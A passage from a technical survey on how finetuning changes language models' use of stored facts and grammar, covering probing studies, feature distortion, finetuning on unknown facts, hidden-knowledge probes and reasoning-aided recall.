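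### Injected facts and facts from pretraining

A well-known fact appears in pretraining text in many wordings and alongside many other facts. But in the study of two-step questions, the model was trained for 50 epochs on each new fact as a question and an answer. The experiments with single and varied biographies suggest that facts learned this way may be harder to use in other contexts. Tests with injected facts may therefore overstate models' failure to use common knowledge, though they may be more accurate for facts that a model has seen in only one wording.

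Varied wording does not solve every problem. The network that had trouble with even-numbered months had learned from five shuffled biographies per person. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger network on 5 million people with far more variation. When it did not write the majors first, its accuracy at calculating the difference between two majors' luckiness scores was still close to the 1% expected from guessing.

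Finetuning on isolated facts also differs from pretraining in that it rewards a model only for reciting them. Pretraining text also describes what follows from a fact, so predicting that text can reward a model for connecting the two. But the text may already contain the answer to a two-step question, so a model that answers one about well-known facts may have memorised the conclusion. Researchers who teach a model new facts can leave the conclusion out of the training text.

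## What changes when the method of adaptation changes

A finetuned model that fails to use a fact or a rule of grammar may have lost it during finetuning. Most of the probing results discussed so far come from models before finetuning, whereas the challenge set results come from models after finetuning, when their weights had changed. Researchers can test whether finetuning causes the failure by probing the same model before and after, or by adapting copies of it in different ways and comparing them.

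### Grammar probes before and after finetuning

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, finetuned the smaller BERT separately on MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words). They then trained new classifier probes on each model's hidden states for its input words. The table gives the probes' F1 scores for pretrained BERT, followed by the change in points for each finetuned model and for a BERT with random weights.

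| Property | Pretrained BERT | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Grammatical links | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |

As McCoy and colleagues had expected, finetuning on MNLI barely affected the probe for semantic roles, even though models finetuned this way fail on HANS. The loss from finetuning on SQuAD is larger than it looks, because a probe of the random network already scores 77.8 on semantic roles. Pretraining adds only 15 points to that score, and finetuning on SQuAD removed about a fifth of them.

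Merchant and colleagues conclude that the grammar remains available but that the model may not use it in its predictions. One possible reason is that their probes read the hidden states of individual words, while the MNLI head reads only the hidden state of the marker at the start of the input. Information about who did what could remain in the nouns' vectors without reaching the marker.

Finetuning on MNLI mainly changed the top layers. Accuracy did not drop much as long as the last two layers could change, and a BERT model with only three layers did almost as well as the full model. This suggests that most MNLI examples need little processing, which fits the explanation that the finetuning data do not require knowledge of grammar.

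In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) compared probing the marker with probing the average of all the hidden states in a sentence. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model that uses the same weights in every layer. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

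After finetuning on the sentiment of film reviews, the probe's accuracy at the marker fell by 5 to 7 points in layers 7 to 12, but by only 1 to 2 points in the layers below. After finetuning on judgements of whether sentences are grammatical, the accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points in the upper layers. With averaged hidden states, that gain was only 0.7 to 1.7 points. Much of the information was therefore already present in other tokens before finetuning, and the grammar task made it easier to read at the marker.

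Mosbach and colleagues also put the original word-prediction layer back on finetuned BERT and RoBERTa models. Both had become worse at predicting missing words, especially after finetuning on the sentiment task, and the damage came from the last layers. Finetuning can thus disrupt how a model turns its internal representations into words, even if the lower layers still hold the necessary information. Mosbach and colleagues caution that a lower probing score could mean either that the information is gone or that a linear classifier can no longer read it.

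Thus, there is only weak evidence that finetuning erases grammatical knowledge wholesale in these small models. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) likewise found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that finetuning moves examples with different labels apart while largely preserving the original arrangement of the hidden states.

### Feature distortion

Even if finetuning preserves information, it may change the hidden states unevenly, so that a head that suits the training examples does not suit other inputs. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this feature distortion, where the features are the values that the head reads.

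A new head usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Training corrects the errors by changing the head and the features together, but the features change only in the directions in which the training inputs vary. The head adapts to the changed features and then makes errors on inputs that depend on features that did not change.

An invented example shows how this happens. The correct output for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, so multiplying it by 5 always gives the correct output. The head multiplies the feature by a single number *v*, which starts at 0. The only training input is (1, 0), with a correct output of 3.

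If only the head can change, training stops when 0.6*v* = 3, so *v* = 5. For the new input (0, 1), the model gives 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is correct even though *x*₂ was always zero in training.

Full finetuning can also change the feature's two weights, *b*₁ = 0.6 and *b*₂ = 0.8. With an error of *e* = 3 − *vb*₁, each small step changes the three numbers in these proportions:

Δ*v* ∝ *e* × *b*₁  Δ*b*₁ ∝ *e* × *v*  Δ*b*₂ = 0

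The last change is zero because *x*₂ is zero. With very small steps, *v*² and *b*₁² grow by the same amount, so *b*₁² − *v*² stays at 0.36. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 3, at *v* ≈ 1.68 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.78. The head stops far short of 5 because the feature also grew.

| Method | *v* | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Output for (1, 0), correct: 3 | Output for (0, 1), correct: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
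| Full finetuning | 1.68 | 1.78 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Head first, then everything | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |

Training the head first prevents the problem here because it leaves no error to change the feature. A lower learning rate would not help, since the calculation already assumes very small steps, so the low learning rate in XTRAEVAL does not rule out this kind of damage.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, full finetuning does worse on those inputs than training the head alone, no matter when finetuning stops. But when the features are imperfect, full finetuning does better on inputs like those in the training data because it can improve the features.

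The experiments all use images. In one, the training images were sketches and the test images included photographs and paintings of the same kinds of objects. Across ten such shifts between training and test images, average accuracy was 66.2% when only the head was trained, 59.3% with full finetuning, and 68.9% when the head was trained before full finetuning. On images like those in training, the averages were 82.9%, 85.1% and 85.7%, in the same order. Full finetuning beat training the head alone on the two shifted test sets that most resembled the training images.

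Measurements of the features partly support the theory. On a dataset of animal images, full finetuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar kinds. When the head was trained first, both moved about 6% as far as they did under full finetuning.

Merchant and colleagues had found a similar pattern in language models. Finetuning BERT on MNLI or SQuAD changed its hidden states much more for text from the finetuning dataset than for Wikipedia sentences. This matches the predicted uneven change, but it does not show that the change caused errors on HANS or elsewhere.

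### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier may also have good features but give them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this mainly on images, but also on two language tasks with BERT. In one image task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. The network was right 73.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

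Their remedy is to freeze the finetuned network, discard its head, and train a new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. In MNLI, the shortcut was negation, since words such as "never" often appear in examples labeled as contradictions. In the other language task, BERT had to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut was the mention of a demographic or religious group.

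| BERT task | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The rest of BERT stayed frozen, so the information that made the improvement possible must already have been in the features. A method that trains the whole network to do better on its weakest groups reached 77.7% on the worst MNLI group, so a new head alone achieved about three quarters of that method's improvement.

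The new head also received different training data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the data from that of the method. It also does not show that the features came from pretraining, since finetuning could have taught them. In some of the image experiments, networks without pretraining still learned features that a new head could use. However, when a simple digit correctly predicted every training label and the target feature was whether a picture showed a car or a truck, a new classifier could not recover the target feature with high accuracy.

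These results are compatible with feature distortion. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly tested combinations that were rare but present in training, so finetuning could adapt the features to them. Kumar and colleagues tested kinds of images absent from training. The subject-object swaps in HANS are closer to a rare combination, because MNLI contains a few counterexamples to the overlap rule. Retraining only the head of an MNLI model on such swaps would show whether the information about who did what reaches the marker.

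### Which facts the finetuning data contain

For factual questions, researchers have kept the finetuning method much the same and varied the facts in the training questions. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared finetuning on well-known facts with finetuning on little-known ones.

One controlled test compared two copies of a model, each finetuned on half of a set of questions about countries, sports and occupations. The answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One half had popular subjects, as in "In what country is Chrysler?", and the other had obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the copy finetuned on popular subjects answered 44.5% correctly, and the other copy 37.4%. The unchanged model, prompted without examples, answered 20.1% correctly, so even the worse training set helped overall.

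In this training data, the type of question is a shortcut because it perfectly predicts the answer without the subject's name. If the model strongly associates Chrysler with the United States, finetuning can reinforce the use of the name. The model associates an obscure company's name only weakly with a country, so finetuning reinforces the shortcut instead. This resembles Lovering and colleagues' account if we treat the name as the target feature, which is easier to extract for popular subjects.

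Ghosal and colleagues worked out the mechanism for a single-layer transformer. It scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from the tokens in the question, weighted by attention, the share of influence each token receives. A fact's salience is the contribution the subject's token makes to the right answer.

Suppose that an obscure cricketer's name adds 2 to the score for "cricket", a famous cricketer's name adds 6, and the words "what sport" add 3 to the score for "soccer", each weighted by its share of attention. If the obscure player's name gets 70% of the attention and "what sport" gets the rest, "cricket" scores 1.4 and "soccer" scores 0.9. If finetuning lowers the name's share to 50%, "soccer" scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.0, although the stored link between the player and cricket has not changed. For the famous player, "cricket" still scores higher, at 3.0 to 1.5.

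The larger models behaved as this account predicts. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model attended less to subjects' names after finetuning on obscure subjects. The two copies did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on questions about less popular subjects. These measurements do not prove that the lower attention caused the errors.

In a simulation, the difference appeared even when the network could reproduce every fact in the form used in pretraining, though more pretraining reduced it. The effect also appeared with ordinary training data, where answers vary. On history questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama model scored 61.4% after finetuning on the half of the examples most familiar to it, 58.8% after finetuning on all of them and 55.6% after finetuning on the least familiar half.

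#### Facts that are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman et al. (2024) measured what Google's PaLM 2-S model knew before they finetuned it. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right every time, maybe known if it was right only some of the time, weakly known if the right answer appeared only when they sampled at random from the model's predictions, and unknown if the right answer never appeared.

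They then finetuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on other facts. The table shows its accuracy on two kinds of test facts, when training stopped at the best point and after 50 epochs.

| Finetuning facts | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 epochs | Maybe known, stopped early | Maybe known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |
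| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |

After 50 epochs of finetuning on facts it did not know, the model failed on 44% of the facts it had previously stated every time. It still answered in words, so neither a new head nor a switch to classification can explain the failure. This is strong evidence that finetuning itself can create a gap between what a model could state and what it can use. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and nearly all the damage appeared after the point where a developer would normally stop training.

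Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the accuracy on the full test set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the finetuning set made up of questions about known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer. If half the facts in the set are unknown, learning them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were not in the finetuning data, so the model had not merely confused similar facts.

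Maybe-known facts were better training data than highly known ones. Finetuning on them raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts by nearly 10 points more, with almost no loss of accuracy on highly known facts. Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" stopped accuracy from falling with longer training, but the model then declined to answer over 40% of the test questions.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023), also found that finetuning a model to supply facts could make it worse overall. Combining model mixing with continued training on the pretraining task during finetuning led to a large improvement.

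### Restoring answers with a prompt

If finetuning on unknown facts erased other facts, changing the prompt should not bring them back. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) finetuned copies of newer models on known or unknown facts, then tested them with and without worked examples in the prompt, some of which included written reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B when training stopped early.

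| Test questions | Unknown facts, plain question | Known facts, plain question | Unknown facts, with examples | Known facts, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 28.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| PopQA | 31.3% | 36.8% | 39.8% | 38.8% |
| MMLU | 34.9% | 37.5% | 54.8% | 67.6% |

On EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' facts, changing the prompt reduced the difference between the two copies from 12 points to 2. The prompt did not alter the weights, so the copy finetuned on unknown facts must have retained much of the knowledge it had failed to use. Even when the copies were trained to convergence, prompting reduced the difference from 13.7 points to 3.3.

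The procedure somewhat favours this conclusion. Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the copy finetuned on unknown facts. They also compared total scores, which do not show whether the prompts restored the same facts that finetuning made unavailable. On MMLU, examples helped both copies but widened the difference to 13 points. The researchers suggest that MMLU's varied and complex questions may be responsible.

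In a further test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was finetuned on questions with symbols inserted into the names. It answered 44.7% of similarly altered test questions correctly, but 84.1% when told to clean up each name and reason before answering. A copy trained and tested on normal names scored 83.1% without such instructions. The model had clearly kept the facts, but its low initial score may show only that it had trouble reading the altered names, not that it had lost access to the facts.

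### What a recovery proves about the failure

When a new method succeeds where a model had failed, the result is most informative if the model's weights are unchanged and the method does not supply the answer. Gong and colleagues' prompts come close to meeting both conditions, so missing knowledge cannot explain all the failures they reversed. If a new head trained on frozen features succeeds, that also shows the features still contain relevant information, but the training examples may have supplied part of the solution.

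Other comparisons apply each method to a fresh copy of the pretrained model. If training only the head succeeds where full finetuning fails, the pretrained features must have been useful for the task. To learn whether the fully finetuned copy lost the information or stopped using it, researchers would have to try to recover it from that copy.

Any recovery method also needs the controls that XTRAEVAL lacked, such as a network with random weights or facts the model never had. Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts provide such a control, because the finetuned models answered at most 3.2% of them correctly.

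Even a well-controlled experiment that gets a model to use its knowledge may not show why the model failed to use it before, because a remedy can work around a fault without fixing it. Worked examples might redirect the model's attention to the subject's name, or they might lead it to the fact by another route. Similarly, adding counterexamples to MNLI improved BERT's use of grammar, but we would expect this improvement if the original data did not require grammar, and also if the shortcut was easier to extract.

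A failed attempt to recover knowledge is also hard to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or may be stored in a form that the method cannot reach.

### Latent knowledge and the speed of learning

Finetuning can also bring out facts that a model rarely states. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recall the identifiers of 800 terms from a medical catalogue of symptoms and signs, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). Before finetuning, the model's most likely answer was right for only 22 terms. They then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct.

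The model learned the terms it had latent knowledge of in an average of 2.9 epochs, compared with 11.4 for the rest. By epoch 20, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Terms for which at least a tenth of the random answers were correct took one epoch on average. After accounting for how often the terms and identifiers appeared in the biomedical literature and in curated databases, latent knowledge still made a term about 2.6 or 2.7 times as likely to be learned at a given point. The averages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 7% of the terms.

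The training examples here contained the identifiers, so faster learning is weaker evidence of recovery than a correct answer about a term left out of the finetuning data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore also tested a catalogue of gene functions, training the model on 400 terms and withholding another 400. At some point during finetuning, the model gave the right identifier for 5.8% of the withheld terms that it had not answered correctly at first, and it was more likely to do so for terms about which it had latent knowledge.

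Gekhman and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Before finetuning, their model's most likely answer was wrong for every weakly known and unknown test question. After finetuning with early stopping on a natural mixture of facts, which included none of the test facts, it correctly answered 14.1% of the weakly known questions but only 1.8% of the unknown ones.

Finetuning on the gene catalogue also made the model get some identifiers wrong that it had previously gotten right. Before finetuning, it gave 43 correct answers, 22 for terms in the training set and 21 for withheld terms. It was more likely to lose correct answers for the withheld terms.

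## Probes of hidden states compared with a model's answers

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi searched for latent knowledge by sampling many answers from a model. Other researchers search for it in the hidden states of instruction-tuned chat models. They ask whether these states separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does.

Comparing a probe with a chat model's answers differs from comparing it with a finetuned classifier in three ways. The same weights produce the hidden states and the answers, so finetuning for a downstream task cannot explain why the probe and the answers disagree. A model can also count as knowing a fact it does not state, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues counted only stated facts as known. Finally, only the probe learns from labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

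### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single answer is an unreliable measure of what a model knows, because it varies with the wording of the question and with the method of choosing words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a model ranks many answers to the same question. Let *A* be the set of right answers to a question *q*, including different ways of writing them, and *W* a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function *S* uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge according to *S* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

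*K* = (1 / |*A*||*W*|) Σ 1[*S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *w*)]

The sum runs over every pair of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *w*, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Knowledge is perfect when *K* = 1.

Suppose the question is what the capital of France is. The right answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the wrong ones are Lyon, London and Marseille, so there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. One scoring function ranks the answers Paris, Lyon, London, Marseille, the city of Paris. "Paris" ranks above all three wrong answers and "the city of Paris" above none, so *K* = 3/6 = 0.5. Another function ranks them Lyon, Paris, the city of Paris, London, Marseille. Each right answer ranks above two wrong ones, so *K* = 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The second function has the higher *K* even though its top answer, Lyon, is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues discuss the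 same two rankings in an appendix but give the values as 3/10 and 4/10. They seem to have divided by all ten pairs among the five answers instead of the six that their formula counts.

Their questions covered four relations from EntityQuestions: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. These have many possible answers, which makes guessing difficult. The models were the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of about 1,700 test questions, a model gave one answer by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and 1,000 more by random sampling. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the database's answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it. Another language model graded all the answers.

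They compared an internal score with three external ones, which use only the probabilities a model assigns to its output:

- the probability of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), the probability that the model picks "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

The internal score came from a linear probe of the hidden state after the model had read the question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, they argue, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows anything about a question instead of which answer is right.

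The probe gave a higher *K* than any external score for every model and relation. On average, its *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Gekhman and colleagues call this excess "hidden knowledge".

P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models could recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to generate. The 40% is only the probe's gain over P(True).

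### What the probe may have learned

The true gap could be smaller or larger than 40%. Gekhman and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound because there may be a better internal score than a linear probe, which would widen the gap. There may also be a better external score, which would narrow it. They define hidden knowledge as an advantage over all possible external scores, but they tested only three, and for one of these, P(True), they used one prompt without worked examples.

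The probe also had an advantage in training. Like the output layer that produces P(True), a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, though researchers choose the layer. The probe's weights were learned from 2,000 questions about the same four relations as the test, whereas those behind P(True) come from the model's general training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the probe's training on the task. Gekhman and colleagues report no comparison with a model finetuned to verify answers on the same questions. Finetuning would change the weights, so the new model's answers would not count as an external score of the original, but the comparison would show how much this training helps. Tuning a soft prompt for P(True) on those questions would keep the weights fixed.

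They did guard against the probe learning the test facts during training. The training and test questions ask about different people and things and have no answers in common. An appendix also reports classifiers trained only on the text of the questions and answers. These did no better than chance on the test questions, while the probe scored 64%.

These controls do not rule out that the probe learned to detect plausible answers. A classifier given only the text has no information about the nationality of the book or the author, so it cannot tell that a Finnish novel is unlikely to have a Brazilian author. The language model's hidden states may reflect both nationalities, and a probe could use the match even if the model has no record of who wrote the book. The probe would still be drawing on knowledge in the model's weights, but that knowledge would not include the author's identity. This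 strategy is harder here because the model generated the wrong answers, so many should already be plausible. Hiding the name in each question would not measure the problem, because it would also hide the nationality. A better test would add wrong answers that match the right one in nationality, period and genre.

One of the examples in *Inside-Out* shows how a cruder cue could work. The question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

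| Answer | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers first. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would do the same without any knowledge of buses. The probe's highest score is below 0.5, so it would reject all six answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier, but *K* uses only the order of the scores.

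### Right answers that a model never generates

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For these questions, Gekhman and colleagues checked where the probe ranked the right answer, which they had added from the database. The probe ranked it first in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with only wrong samples.

In a stricter count, they included only those cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%, and the share was 7.2%. This extra condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. The two figures probably differ for some other reason.

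In these cases, the right answer is the only candidate that the model did not write. It comes from a database, and the probe may have learned to favour the database's spelling. In training, all the right answers matched the database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A preference for cleanly written names might therefore help the probe here, though a preference for the model's usual answers would not, since those were wrong. Adding the right answers from other questions as candidates, in the same spelling, would show how often the probe ranks an unrelated name from the database first.

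A model that fails to generate an answer may still be able to express it in another form. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet its P(True) for that answer tied for the highest. In this test, Gekhman and colleagues contrast the probe with the answer's probability, and do not say how often P(True), like the probe, ranks first an answer the model never generated.

### Choosing answers with the probe

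If the probe finds knowledge that a model does not express, it should help choose among the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues had each method select one of the sampled answers to each question and measured how often the selected answer was correct.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
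| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable answer, which needs no probe, gave a gain of 1.1 points. The comparison left out P(True), although it had ranked answers better than the other external scores. The experiment therefore does not show that reading the hidden states works better than asking the model to check its own answers.

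Gemma had the largest amount of hidden knowledge by the first measure but gained the least from the probe, and Llama had the smallest amount and gained 3.3 points. The definition of *K* helps to explain this. Gekhman and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of *i* right answers outranks all *m* wrong ones as

1 − (1 − *K*<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>*i*</sup>

With *K* = 0.9 and one right answer, the chance that the right answer ranks first is 59% against 5 wrong answers but only 12% against 20. These figures are only illustrative, because they treat the comparisons as independent, which they are not. Still, a score can rank right answers above wrong ones in most comparisons and rarely put a right answer first. *K* also counts each recognised spelling of the same answer, while a user needs only one.

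### Right answers among the probable tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge without a probe. They measured Hits@*k*, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the *k* most probable tokens, in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B on facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Hits@1 was 17.2%, Hits@5 was 57.9% and Hits@50 was above 80%. They concluded that the model retains much more knowledge than it states.

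A high rank for a token is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct ranking of whole answers, because a hit does not require the right answer to rank above the wrong ones. For example, a model that knows the names of the fifty American state capitals but not which state each belongs to could place all fifty among its most probable tokens and score a hit at *k* = 50 for every state. If it ranked whole answers, the right capital would on average rank above half of the others, giving a *K* of 0.5, the same as chance.

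The matching rule makes hits even easier to get. Many answers consist of several tokens, so Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer. By that rule, "Ethiopia" is a hit for "Olympia", the capital of Washington state. Even Hits@1 may be too high for this reason. Elsewhere in the same work, Llama-3-8B answered only 5% to 10% of DBpedia questions correctly with greedy decoding. Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@*k* reflects real knowledge because it ranks models differently from accuracy, but a measure of loose guesses could also rank them differently. Shuffling the right answers between questions would show how many hits occur by chance.

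In their second experiment, the model must produce the answer. The prompt first let models reply "unsure", and Tao and colleagues then blocked the tokens for that reply. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. The "unsure" option had thus suppressed some right answers, though forced answers also include some lucky guesses. The smaller model's gain is modest next to its Hits@100 of 90.5% on the same subjects.

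### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Researchers cannot probe the hidden states of most commercial models, whose weights are private. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* instead compares a model's answers in different contexts. The study introduced WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models on it.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers show it the original text up to the point where the last part of the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The model passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either task are right. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask it four questions without that text. Two follow the order of the source, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band first played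 at the Boardwalk club. The model has to be right more than half the time on all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about 25% to 34%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share encoded but impossible to recall directly rose to as much as 40%, because larger models store more facts and so can have more that are inaccessible.

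Rare facts were particularly hard to recall. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last two rows cover only encoded facts. "Thinking" means the model wrote out intermediate text before answering.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
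| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Reversed questions were also harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. However, models did no worse on reversed questions when these were multiple-choice. They could recognise answers they failed to produce, as in the comparison between P(True) and generated answers.

The size of the recall problem depends partly on how strict the test for knowing is. If GPT-5 only had to answer in the original direction, it would fail on about 17% of encoded facts. The encoding test may also count some inferences from the surrounding text as memories. The researchers tried to select facts that can't be inferred from the text, and the smallest Gemma model failed on most of them, though small models are also worse at making inferences. Testing models on articles written after their training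 ended would measure how often the text alone is enough to infer the fact.

The researchers suggest that hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context. If so, a model would output some of the answers that a probe finds in its hidden states when given a prompt that resembles the text it learned them from.

### Recall through reasoning

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did better when they wrote down a stored fact before using it. Thinking before answering can also help with questions that ask only for the fact itself, which have no intermediate step to write down. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models trained to think first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without thinking, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. The two shares should be closer if thinking mainly helped models to guess. Thinking also raised the share of right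 answers when models answered the same question repeatedly, so the improvement did not come from trying a wider range of answers.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this works. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which allow reasoning to be turned on or off without changing the weights. The questions came from EntityQuestions and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, 90% of which need only one fact. The main measure was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right, for *k* up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that required several steps did not clearly benefit more than the others.

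Pass@*k* at high values of *k* can reward guessing. If the answer is a year, a model that tries many years will eventually name the right one. The majority rule in WikiProfile gives stronger evidence of recall. Reasoning also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash when it gave only one answer to each question, as these results show.

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
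| Meaningless text in place of the reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that mentions facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

In the second condition, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. This gives the model more tokens to process before it answers but no new information. Part of the gain could come from switching to the reasoning mode, so they also tried the phrase just once. The longer version did better, which suggests that the additional computation helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. If the rows cover the same questions, the meaningless text produced more than three quarters of the gain from ordinary reasoning. At higher values of *k*, it fell further short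 of ordinary reasoning.

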